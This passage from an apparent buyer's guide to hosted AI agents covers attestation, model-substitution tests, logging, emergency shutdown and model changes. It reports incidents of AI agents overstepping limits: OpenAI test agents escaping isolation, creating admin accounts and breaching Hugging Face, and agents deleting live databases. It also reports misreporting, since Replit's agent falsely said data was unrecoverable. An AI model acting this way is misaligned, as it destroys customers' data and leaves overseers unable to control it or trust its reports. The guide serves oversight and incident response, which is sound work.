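An auditor can inspect a server in March and have no idea what it runs in April. Remote attestation lets a buyer check from a distance, as often as it likes, which software a machine has loaded. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, evaluated the hardware behind it, known as a trusted execution environment, as a way to verify which model a provider runs. A typical exchange works like this:

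1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and certifies the matching public key.
2. The vendor starts its software in a protected area of memory that its own administrators cannot read. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
3. The insurer sends a random number, so that the vendor can't reply with an old report.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint, the random number and a new public key created inside the protected area.
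5. The insurer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
6. If both match, the insurer encrypts its data with the new public key, so that only the software named in the report can read it.

The insurer needs a trustworthy source for the fingerprint in step five. If the vendor supplies it and nobody else has seen the code, the insurer learns only that the vendor loaded the program it meant to load. An independent reviewer could inspect the source code, build the program and give its fingerprint to all forty insurers. The reviewer would have to repeat this for every update.

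A successful attestation check is good evidence that a genuine processor loaded a particular program, if the chip has no serious flaw and nobody has stolen its key. The check can also cover the model if the fingerprint includes the model's weights and the evidence extends to the graphics processors that run it. When the vendor rents its model from another company, that company has to provide its own attestation.

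Attestation helps most with promises about the software itself, such as that the vendor's program encrypts every log entry before storing it. It doesn't show that the program works well. On the Saturday when the agent approved every claim, the attestation report could have matched all day, because the approved software was making the mistakes. It also doesn't cover instructions or emails that arrive after the software loads.

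### Testing for a substituted model

Without attestation, a buyer can check the answers it receives for signs that they came from a different model. A vendor that promises an expensive model could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a third of the tested services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. A provider may have compressed the model to run it more cheaply, so a deviation is not necessarily fraud.

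The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints (addresses where customers send requests) from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. These figures are weak evidence about established vendors with signed contracts. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a fingerprint match is evidence, but not proof, of which model answered, and that a service that passes once may change later.

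Researchers have developed several kinds of test:

- One kind compares a service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe two versions. The first compares whole batches of text, while the second generates about 100 local answers for each prompt and checks whether the service's answer ranks among them as chance would predict.
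- Bruckner's test asks for one-word answers. Models that try to pick a random number, for example, have favourites, and the pattern helps to identify the model. The test needs only the text of the answers.
- Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, compare a service with its own earlier behaviour. The buyer doesn't need a copy of the model, but if the vendor used a substitute from the first day, there is no change to find.

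Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackle a harder case, in which the provider replaces only some of the answers. Their method needs the weights of the promised model. It first measures how surprising that model finds each word of an answer. It then computes a score for the whole answer:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings for randomness, which can make all their answers look slightly odd. The method therefore finds the setting that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall. A few answers from another model will still stand out. If too many answers score above 3, the method flags the provider. In the main tests, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

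The team simulated audits of 26 endpoints it classed as honest, and the test wrongly flagged each one in at most 6.9% of its audits. To measure detection, the team mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the promised model. The table shows how often the test caught a provider that replaced 10% of 200 answers.

| Promised model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
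| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

Doubling the number of requests raised one detection rate from 33% to 62% and another from 69% to 93%, but the rate that had been 0% did not change. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. Adapted versions of the two tests that Karvonen and colleagues describe caught none of the main substitutes in short answers, though Mei and colleagues designed that comparison themselves.

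When cheating is rare, even a good test can flag more honest vendors than cheats. If 50 of 1,000 vendors cheat, a test that catches 69% of cheats and wrongly flags 6.9% of honest vendors would flag about 35 cheats and 66 honest vendors. Only about one flagged vendor in three would be cheating. A failed test is a good reason to ask the vendor for an explanation, but not to accuse it of fraud.

The insurer's test would probably flag an honest vendor of hosted agents, because such vendors usually add their own instructions to requests. One endpoint in the study openly added instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. The insurer could ask for direct access to the model during an audit, or let an independent reviewer run the test with the vendor's instructions included. If the model's developer keeps the weights private,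 only the developer could run this test.

Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest vendor might also try to evade detection by recognising test questions and sending them to the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore use prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Sometimes a service doesn't return enough data. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), rate limits, data policies and missing usage figures ruled out half of the planned comparisons. The study records these cases as uninformative, so a blocked request doesn't count as evidence of a different model.

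### Proof-carrying agent actions

These tests concern the model, whereas *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Zexun Wang, 2026) proposes a certificate as evidence for each thing an agent does. The certificate has the same structure whichever vendor's software runs the agent, and the software adds to it at five checkpoints. For the carpet claim, the software would check whether the agent may request the payment, then open a record, note what the agent assumed (such as an active policy), get any approval needed, and record the result.

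The design has two features worth copying into a log term. Blocked payments get a complete record too, so an auditor can tell a refusal from a missing entry. The certificate also shows whether an approval could have stopped the action. An approval is a real barrier if the insurer's gateway holds the payment until a claims handler agrees, but not if the vendor reports the payment afterwards and someone clicks "approved". An ordinary log might record both in the same way.

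The certificate is weaker evidence than the word "proof" implies. It is mainly a structured record with a fingerprint, and it can contain only what the agent's software reports. Wang rates control over managed platforms as "selective", because the remote vendor still carries out part of the work. In a test of 96 cases across four kinds of runtime, the system had only 51.6% of the receipts it expected from the agents' software. Wang attributes the shortfall to runtimes that report events only after they happen.

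The system chose the right response, such as allowing an action or asking for approval, in all 96 test cases, while a set of fixed rules was right in 58.3% of them. Wang built the system and also wrote the test, which isn't public and expands 24 templates into the 96 cases, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would handle the insurer's claims.

### Keeping evidence without exposing it

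All this evidence contains claimants' private details and the insurer's secrets. Many buyers therefore ask the vendor to delete prompts and answers as soon as the agent has used them (zero retention), or they forbid the vendor's staff to read them. GSA's clause limits human access to government data for similar reasons.

Under zero retention, the insurer loses the evidence it would need after an incident, and the vendor loses evidence that might have cleared it. The vendor may also struggle to fix the fault for its other customers. Even AIUC-1 allows for this conflict, requiring vendors to log an agent's actions and outputs only "where permitted", according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

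The easiest compromise is for the insurer to keep the only copy of the log and show the vendor the relevant records after an incident. This suits a company that can run secure storage. A small city may not be able to, and a leak from its server would expose residents as badly as a leak from the vendor's.

Alternatively, the vendor can store logs that only the buyer can read. The insurer creates a new key pair each day and gives the vendor the public key, which can encrypt records but not decrypt them. The vendor's software encrypts each record as it writes it. After the Saturday failure, the insurer releases that day's private key to named investigators, who can read the records of the 840 payments but no records from other days. When the retention period ends, the insurer destroys the private key, which makes every copy of the records unreadable, including backups.

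Encryption protects the stored log but not the live session, because the vendor's software has to read the email while the agent works on it. If the insurer loses a key, it loses the evidence. The insurer might also refuse to open records that show its own instructions caused the loss. The contract could provide that if either side withholds or destroys records after an incident, a tribunal may assume the records would have hurt that side's case.

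Locked logs also keep the vendor from noticing that forty insurers have received the same fraudulent email. The vendor could keep an unencrypted fingerprint of each email and look for matches, but a fraudster could defeat this by changing one word. An automated filter that checks emails during the session and keeps only its ratings would catch more fraud, although it would sometimes flag honest claimants.

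The parties can also set different retention periods for different parts of a record. Times, tool names, amounts and model versions reveal less than the emails do, so the vendor might keep them for two years and the email text for 90 days. Either side should be able to order a hold on deleting records of the affected sessions as soon as someone suspects a fault. Data-protection law may limit how long a hold can last, so the contract should require a review, perhaps every three months, of whether the investigation still needs the text.

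## Stopping the agent and handling incidents

Even a complete log helps limit losses only if someone acts on it. On the Saturday when the claims agent approved every claim, nobody noticed for two hours, and the insurer and its vendor then took another five hours to stop the agent.

### Where the seven hours went

Suppose the fault began at two in the afternoon:

| Time | Event | Paid out so far |
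|---|---|---|
| 2 pm | The agent starts approving every claim | $0 |
| 4 pm | A claims handler notices | $48,000 |
| 5 pm | The handler reaches a manager, who asks the vendor to stop the agent | $72,000 |
| 8 pm | The request gets through the vendor's support queue to an engineer who can act on it | $144,000 |
| 9 pm | The agent stops | $168,000 |

The loss comes from a simple formula:

loss = payments per hour × average payment × hours until the agent stops

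On Saturday the loss was 120 × $200 × 7, or $168,000, at a rate of $400 a minute. The formula also gives what the loss would have been if one thing had been different.

| Change | Payments per hour | Time until stopped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 7 hours | $168,000 |
| Vendor suspends the agent five minutes after an engineer sees the request | 120 | 6 hours 5 minutes | $146,000 |
| Vendor suspends it five minutes after the insurer sends the request | 120 | 3 hours 5 minutes | $74,000 |
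| Insurer blocks payments itself five minutes after noticing | 120 | 2 hours 5 minutes | $50,000 |
| Insurer allows only 30 payments an hour | 30 | 7 hours | $42,000 |
| Insurer does both | 30 | 2 hours 5 minutes | $12,500 |

The insurer's own block saves more than either promise from the vendor. The hourly cap saves slightly more than the block, even if everyone reacts as slowly as before. The cap would barely disrupt normal work, because the agent could still make a normal day's 333 payments in just over 11 hours.

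These figures assume that the agent works at a steady speed, every payment is wrong, the insurer recovers nothing, no payment goes out after the agent is stopped, and no daily maximum applies. An agent that approves everything will also pay some valid claims, so the real loss could be smaller. The loss could be larger if fraudsters notice the fault and submit bigger claims.

Once the insurer can block payments itself, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the two hours before anyone noticed. An alarm set to go off at the fortieth payment in any weekend hour would have sounded at 2:20. If the insurer had blocked payments five minutes after the alarm, it would have lost $10,000. A storm that floods many houses would also set off the alarm, so someone has to be available to check.

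### Nine steps and who can take them

| Step | Who can do it | What the contract should settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Insurer, from payments and complaints. Vendor, from errors, filters and patterns across customers | The vendor passes on warnings before it is certain |
| Decide to stop | Insurer's duty manager, or the vendor if it sees the danger first | Either may stop the agent on suspicion |
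| Contact the vendor | Insurer | A line that works at all hours, and a list of people whose orders the vendor will follow |
| Suspend new tasks | Vendor. The insurer can also hold back incoming email | Waiting tasks stay in the queue and nobody deletes them |
| Halt tasks under way | Vendor. The insurer's gateway can refuse their requests | The halt covers sub-agents and automatic retries |
| Revoke credentials | Insurer, for keys to its own systems. Vendor, for other keys it holds | The vendor lists every key and account the agent used or created |
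| Preserve evidence | Each side, for its own records | Nobody deletes or rebuilds anything before copying it |
| Reverse actions | Insurer, with its bank and the recipients | The vendor helps at a price fixed in advance |
| Approve a restart | Insurer. The vendor carries it out | The vendor never restarts the agent without written consent |

The insurer should block payments at its gateway as soon as someone decides to stop the agent, before calling the vendor. It still needs the vendor's help, because the agent can read emails and promise policyholders money even when payments are blocked.

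### Deciding without proof

In the best-documented recent case of agents being stopped late, agents that OpenAI was running in security tests escaped their isolation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the attack.

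OpenAI was running the agents for its own research, with reduced safeguards, so the case is poor evidence of how often a commercial agent misbehaves. But it is useful for studying incident response, because Hugging Face was in much the same position as the insurer. Agents running on another company's machines were acting on Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face could not switch them off.

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. On-call staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board and decided the test could continue. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring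 and governance.

The insurer's duty manager may hesitate to stop the agent because the cost of stopping is certain and the fault is only suspected. The insurer can work out in advance how likely a fault must be to justify a pause. If pausing the agent for an hour costs $1,000 in staff time, and an hour of a real fault costs $24,000, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 4%. A contract that lets the insurer suspend the agent only after a proven breach would make the manager wait far too long.

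The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The insurer's gateway could limit Saturday's loss to $8,000 by blocking payments once they reach forty in an hour, and then call the manager.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week later. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

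### Halting, revoking and keeping evidence

A vendor can stop an agent by letting its current tasks finish or by cutting them off. Letting tasks finish leaves less work half-done, which suits routine maintenance, but on Saturday it would have meant more wrong payments. The contract should let the insurer choose. It should also define "stopped" as the moment after which the agent makes no more tool calls. The vendor's acknowledgment of the order isn't enough, because an interrupt can be slow to take effect while tools are running, as on Anthropic's service.

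The vendor also has to find every running copy of the agent. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. They later found a little-used version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. The insurer's vendor should keep a current list of the sessions, sub-agents and scheduled jobs that run in the insurer's name.

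Cancelling the agent's original keys may leave other ways in. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created for themselves. The insurer's agent should have no permission to create accounts in the insurer's systems, but only the vendor can check for extra accounts in its own cloud.

Engineers naturally want to clean up quickly, which can destroy evidence. During an earlier incident in July, OpenAI rebuilt an affected system and wiped the agents' message board, which the people leading the response didn't know existed. In the later investigation, staff kept copies of files from an outside account the agents had used. They found Hugging Face credentials in those files, which prompted the call that connected the two investigations.

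Investigators also need records from before the first known symptom. Hugging Face had to correct its account of how long the attack lasted. The whole campaign took about four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach notes that the duration determines which logs investigators need and which controls were active at the time. For the Saturday failure, the insurer might ask the vendor to preserve everything from the previous week, in case the first wrong payment came before two o'clock.

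### Service levels for containment

The insurer can set four containment service levels for the vendor's part of the shutdown. The targets here are examples, and a vendor with no night staff would charge more to meet them.

| Service level | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notify | Vendor's staff start investigating a possible fault in the insurer's agent, or an alert about it stays unexplained for 30 minutes | Insurer's duty phone receives the warning | 1 hour |
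| Time to suspend | Vendor's system receives a valid order | Agent makes its last tool call | 5 minutes |
| Time to revoke | Vendor's system receives a valid order | Vendor's software can no longer use any of the listed keys | 15 minutes |
| Time to deliver logs | Insurer requests records it doesn't already have | Insurer has the full set, with no gaps in the numbering | 4 hours |

The event that starts the clock can matter more than the target. Suppose the contract promises suspension "within five minutes of notice", and the vendor suspended the agent at 9 pm on Saturday. If notice means when the vendor's system received the request, at 5 pm, the vendor was three hours and 55 minutes late, and the agent paid out $94,000 after the deadline. If it means when an engineer read the request, at 8 pm, the vendor was 55 minutes late, and the agent paid out $22,000 after the deadline.

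Measuring response time from when the vendor receives a stop order is fair to the vendor if it has given the insurer a working address for these orders and its system acknowledges them automatically. The vendor isn't responsible for the hour the insurer spent looking for a manager before the order arrived.

A notification clock that starts when the vendor "confirms" an incident gives the vendor a reason to investigate slowly. OpenAI received its first alert on 27 June, opened a security incident on 5 July, received another alert on 19 July and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. If a contract had counted from confirmation, a call on 20 July would have been on time. But a vendor that reported every alert would send so many false alarms that the insurer might stop reading them, so the example allows 30 minutes to explain an alert.

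If incident deadlines run only from the buyer's report of a problem, they may never start, because the buyer may not notice the problem. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026) reports that agents under evaluation read confidential files at several Indian companies. The companies did not detect this access, and the model providers disclosed the cases voluntarily.

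The insurer can measure how long suspension takes by comparing the time of its order with the time of the last request to reach its gateway. It can't see tool calls that stay inside the vendor's cloud, so the vendor should also supply the closing record of each session. Only the vendor knows when its first alert went off. The contract should therefore require it to hand over the original timestamped alert, and an auditor can check a sample.

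Drills test whether the targets are realistic. The insurer could set up a test agent with invented claims and a dummy bank account, then send a real stop order at an hour the vendor doesn't expect. The agent should have one task waiting, one in the middle of a slow tool call and one that has started a sub-agent, since a stop that works on an idle agent may not halt these tasks. The drill should also test whether the insurer's duty manager answers the phone on a weekend.

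One successful drill is weak evidence that a vendor can reliably meet the deadline. A vendor that meets it 80% of the time has a 41% chance of passing four quarterly drills in a row, but only a 7% chance of passing twelve monthly ones. Monthly drills are affordable if software sends the order and measures the response.

A higher liability cap for payments made after the deadline would be a better remedy for missing it than an availability credit. At $400 a minute, both sides can estimate the cost of a delay before they sign. The insurer should also be able to leave without a penalty after repeated failures in drills.

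### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit runs an online platform where an AI agent writes and operates software for customers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was publicly testing the platform. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. But the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

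When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission, ignored his instructions and "panicked" when a query came back empty. It also told him that he could not restore the data. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, it said it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Over the following weekend, the company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. It also improved its restore function and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SFist (2025) reports that Masad offered Lemkin a refund. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a Replit spokesperson said that developers previously had to set up the separation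 themselves and that the agent could no longer modify live data.

The public account comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and Replit's replies, so it shows what happened more clearly than why. The agent's messages about panicking are not evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Lemkin's freeze was apparently an instruction that the agent could disregard, while the separation Replit added later is enforced in software. Buyers should find out which kind of control a vendor's "pause" button uses. They also need a way to restore data without the agent, and a person at the vendor who can confirm what is recoverable. Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's answer.

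### Payments with no known result

When the vendor stops an agent in the middle of its work, it may be unclear whether some actions succeeded. Suppose the vendor's log lists 843 payment requests, the insurer's gateway has sent 841 to the bank, and the bank has confirmed 840. Two payments never left the insurer, and the result of a third is unknown.

The gateway will hold any repeat of the payment whose outcome is unknown until someone checks with the bank. Until then, staff shouldn't tell the policyholder that the payment failed. The vendor should hand over a list of unfinished tasks and keep them from resuming automatically. Otherwise, the two payments that were never sent may go out when the agent restarts.

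The insurer then has to deal with the 840 completed payments. It should call the bank first, because the bank may be able to cancel any weekend transfers that have not settled. Staff also need to separate the valid claims from the wrong ones, which would take 70 hours at five minutes per claim.

Some actions can't be reversed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to get its user into classes. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The insurer's agent could likewise email one policyholder's medical details to another, and no later message could undo the disclosure.

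For actions that are hard to reverse, a delay may protect the buyer better than a fast stop. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, whose software serves car-rental companies. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The reports don't make clear whether a vendor was hosting the agent, but the deletion took nine seconds, which is too fast for any emergency line to have stopped it.

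Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, already had a feature that delayed deletions, but requests sent by software bypassed it. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data and extended its 48-hour delay to those requests.

The insurer could apply the same idea by holding every payment for two hours before sending it. On Saturday, the first wrong payment would have left at 4:00, just as the claims handler noticed the problem. If the insurer had blocked payments at 4:05, only ten wrong payments would have gone out, for a loss of $2,000. Honest policyholders would wait two hours longer for their money, but most would hardly notice.

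### Approving a restart

OpenAI's earlier incident shows the danger of restarting too soon. The company opened a security incident on 5 July after agents overloaded a shared system and caused an outage. Staff removed exposed credentials, closed a known route to extra permissions and rebuilt the system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that tests then resumed before anyone understood the wider implications. Another team had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

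After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was stricter. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume with limited network access and more monitoring. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk security tests.

The insurer's vendor might fix the visible fault on Sunday and want to restart the agent on Monday morning. Before agreeing, the insurer should ask what caused the fault and whether other teams or customers have reported anything similar. It should also run Saturday's claims through the repaired agent in a test system. If the agent passes, it could restart with a limit of ten payments an hour and human approval for each one, then return to normal operation over a week.

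Even when nobody finds the cause, the insurer may decide to restart the agent if its own limits would keep the losses from another failure acceptable, but it should make that decision itself. The contract should also settle who pays during the pause, since a vendor that loses its fee every day has a reason to call the agent safe. One fair arrangement is to suspend the fee if the vendor's software was at fault and charge it as usual if the insurer raised a false alarm.

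### When stopping the agent does harm

If the claims agent stops over a weekend, some policyholders wait until Monday. Stopping a city's housing-benefit agent could do more harm, because tenants may miss their rent if it goes down on the last day of the month. The official on duty may therefore hesitate to stop it even when there are good reasons to.

A partial stop can make the choice easier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend systems that keep some functions working when others fail. The city could stop the agent from making new decisions while ordinary software pays existing tenants the same amount as last month, and staff could correct any errors later. The insurer could let its agent keep sorting emails and drafting replies, but have a person handle every payment.

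The buyer also needs enough people to take over. If a claim takes five minutes, 333 claims a day come to nearly 28 hours of work, enough for about four full-time staff. An insurer that dismissed its claims handlers after buying the agent may have nobody who knows the work. An insurer could avoid this by keeping a few handlers in practice with a share of ordinary claims, or by paying an outside firm to be on call.

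Some laws will make a human fallback necessary anyway. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or to call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

### A stop button on a shared system

Vendors have good reasons to resist giving customers a shutdown button. If forty insurers share the same servers and software, a button that stops the whole system would let one worried customer interrupt service for the other thirty-nine. Anyone who stole the login for the button could do the same deliberately.

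The vendor can avoid this by suspending one customer at a time. Its software already has to label each session by insurer to keep their data apart. The vendor can use the same label to hold one insurer's waiting tasks, refuse its agent's tool calls and disable its keys, while other customers' agents keep working. If a vendor can't do this, the insurer should ask how well the vendor separates customers in general.

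Some vendors are building even narrower controls. Fortune (2026) describes a demonstration in May by ServiceNow, which sells software for managing business operations. After a simulated attack, one button revoked a single agent's permissions, traced what the agent had done across other systems and opened an urgent security incident. A staged demonstration doesn't show how quickly the button would work on an agent with tasks under way, so a buyer would still need to run drills.

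Suspending the agent for only one customer also limits the damage from a stolen login or a false alarm. The insurer can let any one of its named staff order a stop, accepting some risk of an unnecessary one, and require two people to approve a restart. The stop order should work even when the insurer's normal login system is down, since one attack could otherwise disable both.

When a fault is in software that all the customers share, suspending one customer's agent does not protect the others. If the first insurer stops its agent and the same fault is affecting the other thirty-nine, together they lose $15,600 a minute. Only the vendor can see that the fault is shared and stop every agent at once. The contract should therefore require the vendor to check within 30 minutes of any customer's emergency stop whether others are affected, and to warn those customers without naming the one that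 stopped its agent.

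## Model changes, supplier withdrawal and exit

An update the insurer knew nothing about could have caused the fault that made the claims agent approve every claim that Saturday. The vendor and its suppliers can change almost every part of a hosted agent without the buyer doing anything.

### Changes the buyer doesn't make

On 8 October 2026 Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so software built on the old model kept running but used the new one. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects software companies' announcements, Google will do the same with Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December. Google warns that the replacement may do more reasoning on complex tasks, which can make it slower and more expensive. If the insurer's agent is set to drop any reply that takes over 30 seconds,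 it could start failing on its hardest claims.

An agent's tools can change too. In September Google replaced Antigravity, an agent it hosts for customers, with a new version. The old version edited a file by rewriting all of it, while the new one replaces selected lines, using a tool with a different name. A customer's alarm triggered by calls to the old tool would have stopped going off while the agent went on editing files.

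A supplier can change a model's safety filter without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. If the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Edited instructions and new subcontractors are harder to notice. If the vendor adds a line telling the agent to settle doubtful claims quickly, the insurer may see only that payments have risen. It may not notice any change if the vendor moves the agent to a cheaper cloud company.

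Many buyers try to prevent surprises by having the vendor use a fixed model version, which usually has a date in its name. This is worth doing, but the rest of the agent can still change. To keep the whole agent fixed, the vendor would have to number each release and treat any change to the model, the vendor's or buyer's instructions, the tools, the filters, the settings or the suppliers as a new release. The vendor may not know when its model supplier adjusts a filter, so it can fairly promise only to pass on what it learns about those changes.

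### Terms for a new release

The insurer could ask for terms like these:

1. The vendor will give 45 days' notice of a new release, with a description of what has changed and the results of its own tests.
2. For at least 30 of those days, the insurer can use the old and new releases side by side, both with its own instructions and settings.
3. The insurer may run its own tests and refuse a release that fails a threshold the two sides have agreed in advance.
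4. If it refuses, the vendor will keep the old release running for 90 days or until the model's developer retires the model, whichever comes first. The insurer may then leave without a penalty.
5. For 30 days after a switch, the insurer can order a return to the old release, and the vendor will complete it within four hours.
6. The vendor may fix an urgent security flaw immediately. It will change only what the fix requires and tell the insurer within 24 hours, and the insurer may pause the agent while it retests.

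The 30 days in item two match the period in GSA's clause for a contractor replacing a major version. Zava advises buyers to ask when that period starts and which network address their staff can use to reach the new version. He would run the same cases through both versions and compare the acceptable answers, failed tasks, response times and cost per completed task. The insurer could run the new version on copies of the day's real claims, as long as that version's payment requests go to a dummy account, since otherwise both versions might pay the same claim.

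The vendor will object to item four because forty insurers could be on several different releases, and the vendor would have to fix security flaws in all of them. The 90-day limit is meant to keep that work manageable. Going back to the old release under item five doesn't recover any payments, and the old release may be unable to read notes that the new one has saved, so the vendor should copy the agent's memory before each switch.

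Item six is in the insurer's interest, because an attacker could strike within the 45 days. But a vendor could call any update urgent, so the contract should define "urgent", perhaps as fixing a flaw that someone is exploiting or could soon exploit. Even a real security fix can disrupt ordinary work. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5's new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

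The insurer should keep its test cases and scoring rules on its own computers. OpenAI scheduled its service for running such tests to close on 30 November, and Zava points out that Anthropic retired a model on the same day. A customer that relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a new model.

### How much notice model developers give

If the vendor rents its model from a developer, the developer's notice period limits how much notice the vendor can promise. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent pages from OpenAI and Google.

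| Developer | Minimum notice | Recent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Sonnet 4.5: 61 days. Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly only 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 6 months. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Google | Release notes give dates model by model | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 103 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days. Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days |

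OpenAI's minimum notice periods don't apply if safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement. The company doesn't explain on its page why it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. One developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that it was shutting them down "without required notice".

These notices go to the developer's direct customers, usually the vendor rather than the insurer. Suppose the vendor has 60 days to replace a model. If it spends 20 days choosing a successor and 25 adapting its instructions, the insurer has 15 days left to test, half of what item two requires. The vendor could avoid this by preparing a successor before any notice arrives. Anthropic helps by publishing the earliest date it might retire each current model. The contract could require the vendor to use only models with at least nine months left before that date.

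Vendors that use a model through a cloud provider need to check that provider's retirement dates as well as the model developer's. Amazon Bedrock, for example, sets its own retirement schedule for Anthropic's models.

After the retirement date, requests to an Anthropic model fail with an error, whereas Google redirected requests for the Gemini models in the examples above to other models, except 2.0 Flash, which it shut down. A redirect is probably better for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, but an agent that pays claims should stop, because nobody has tested it with the new model. The insurer can ask the vendor to treat an answer as an error if it comes from a model other than the one requested.

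### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose the insurer tests a new release on 300 claims and the agent handles all of them correctly. The agent may still fail sometimes, and a short calculation shows how often. If it fails on a share *p* of claims, and the claims are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper 95% bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%.

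An agent that fails on 1% or more of claims would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. Passing doesn't mean that the agent fails on 1% of claims, or that there is a 95% chance that its failure rate is below 1%. For the insurer, 1% of 10,000 monthly payments is 100 payments, or $20,000. To support a bound of 0.1%, the insurer would need 3,000 clean trials.

A few failures raise the bound, but less than one might expect:

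| Failures | Upper 95% bound after 300 trials | After 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 0.9% |

Requiring a perfect score on 300 claims can be unfair to the vendor, because an agent that fails on one claim in 1,000 would fail that test 26% of the time. If the insurer uses 1,000 claims and allows up to four failures, the same agent would pass more than 99% of the time, and a pass would still support a bound below 1% on the failure rate.

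The calculation assumes that the insurer runs the test once. If the vendor submits ten releases that each fail on 1% of claims, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will handle all 300 test claims correctly. The insurer should therefore record every attempt and use new claims each time. The claims must also be a random sample of the agent's real work. If the insurer writes ten claims and changes the names to make 300, it has tested little more than ten situations.

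Even a well-run test will probably miss rare failures. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it, but in normal work it would appear about once a month. Other faults affect no claims for months and then affect every claim. If the Saturday fault depended on something that happened only that day, a random sample of earlier claims could not have revealed it.

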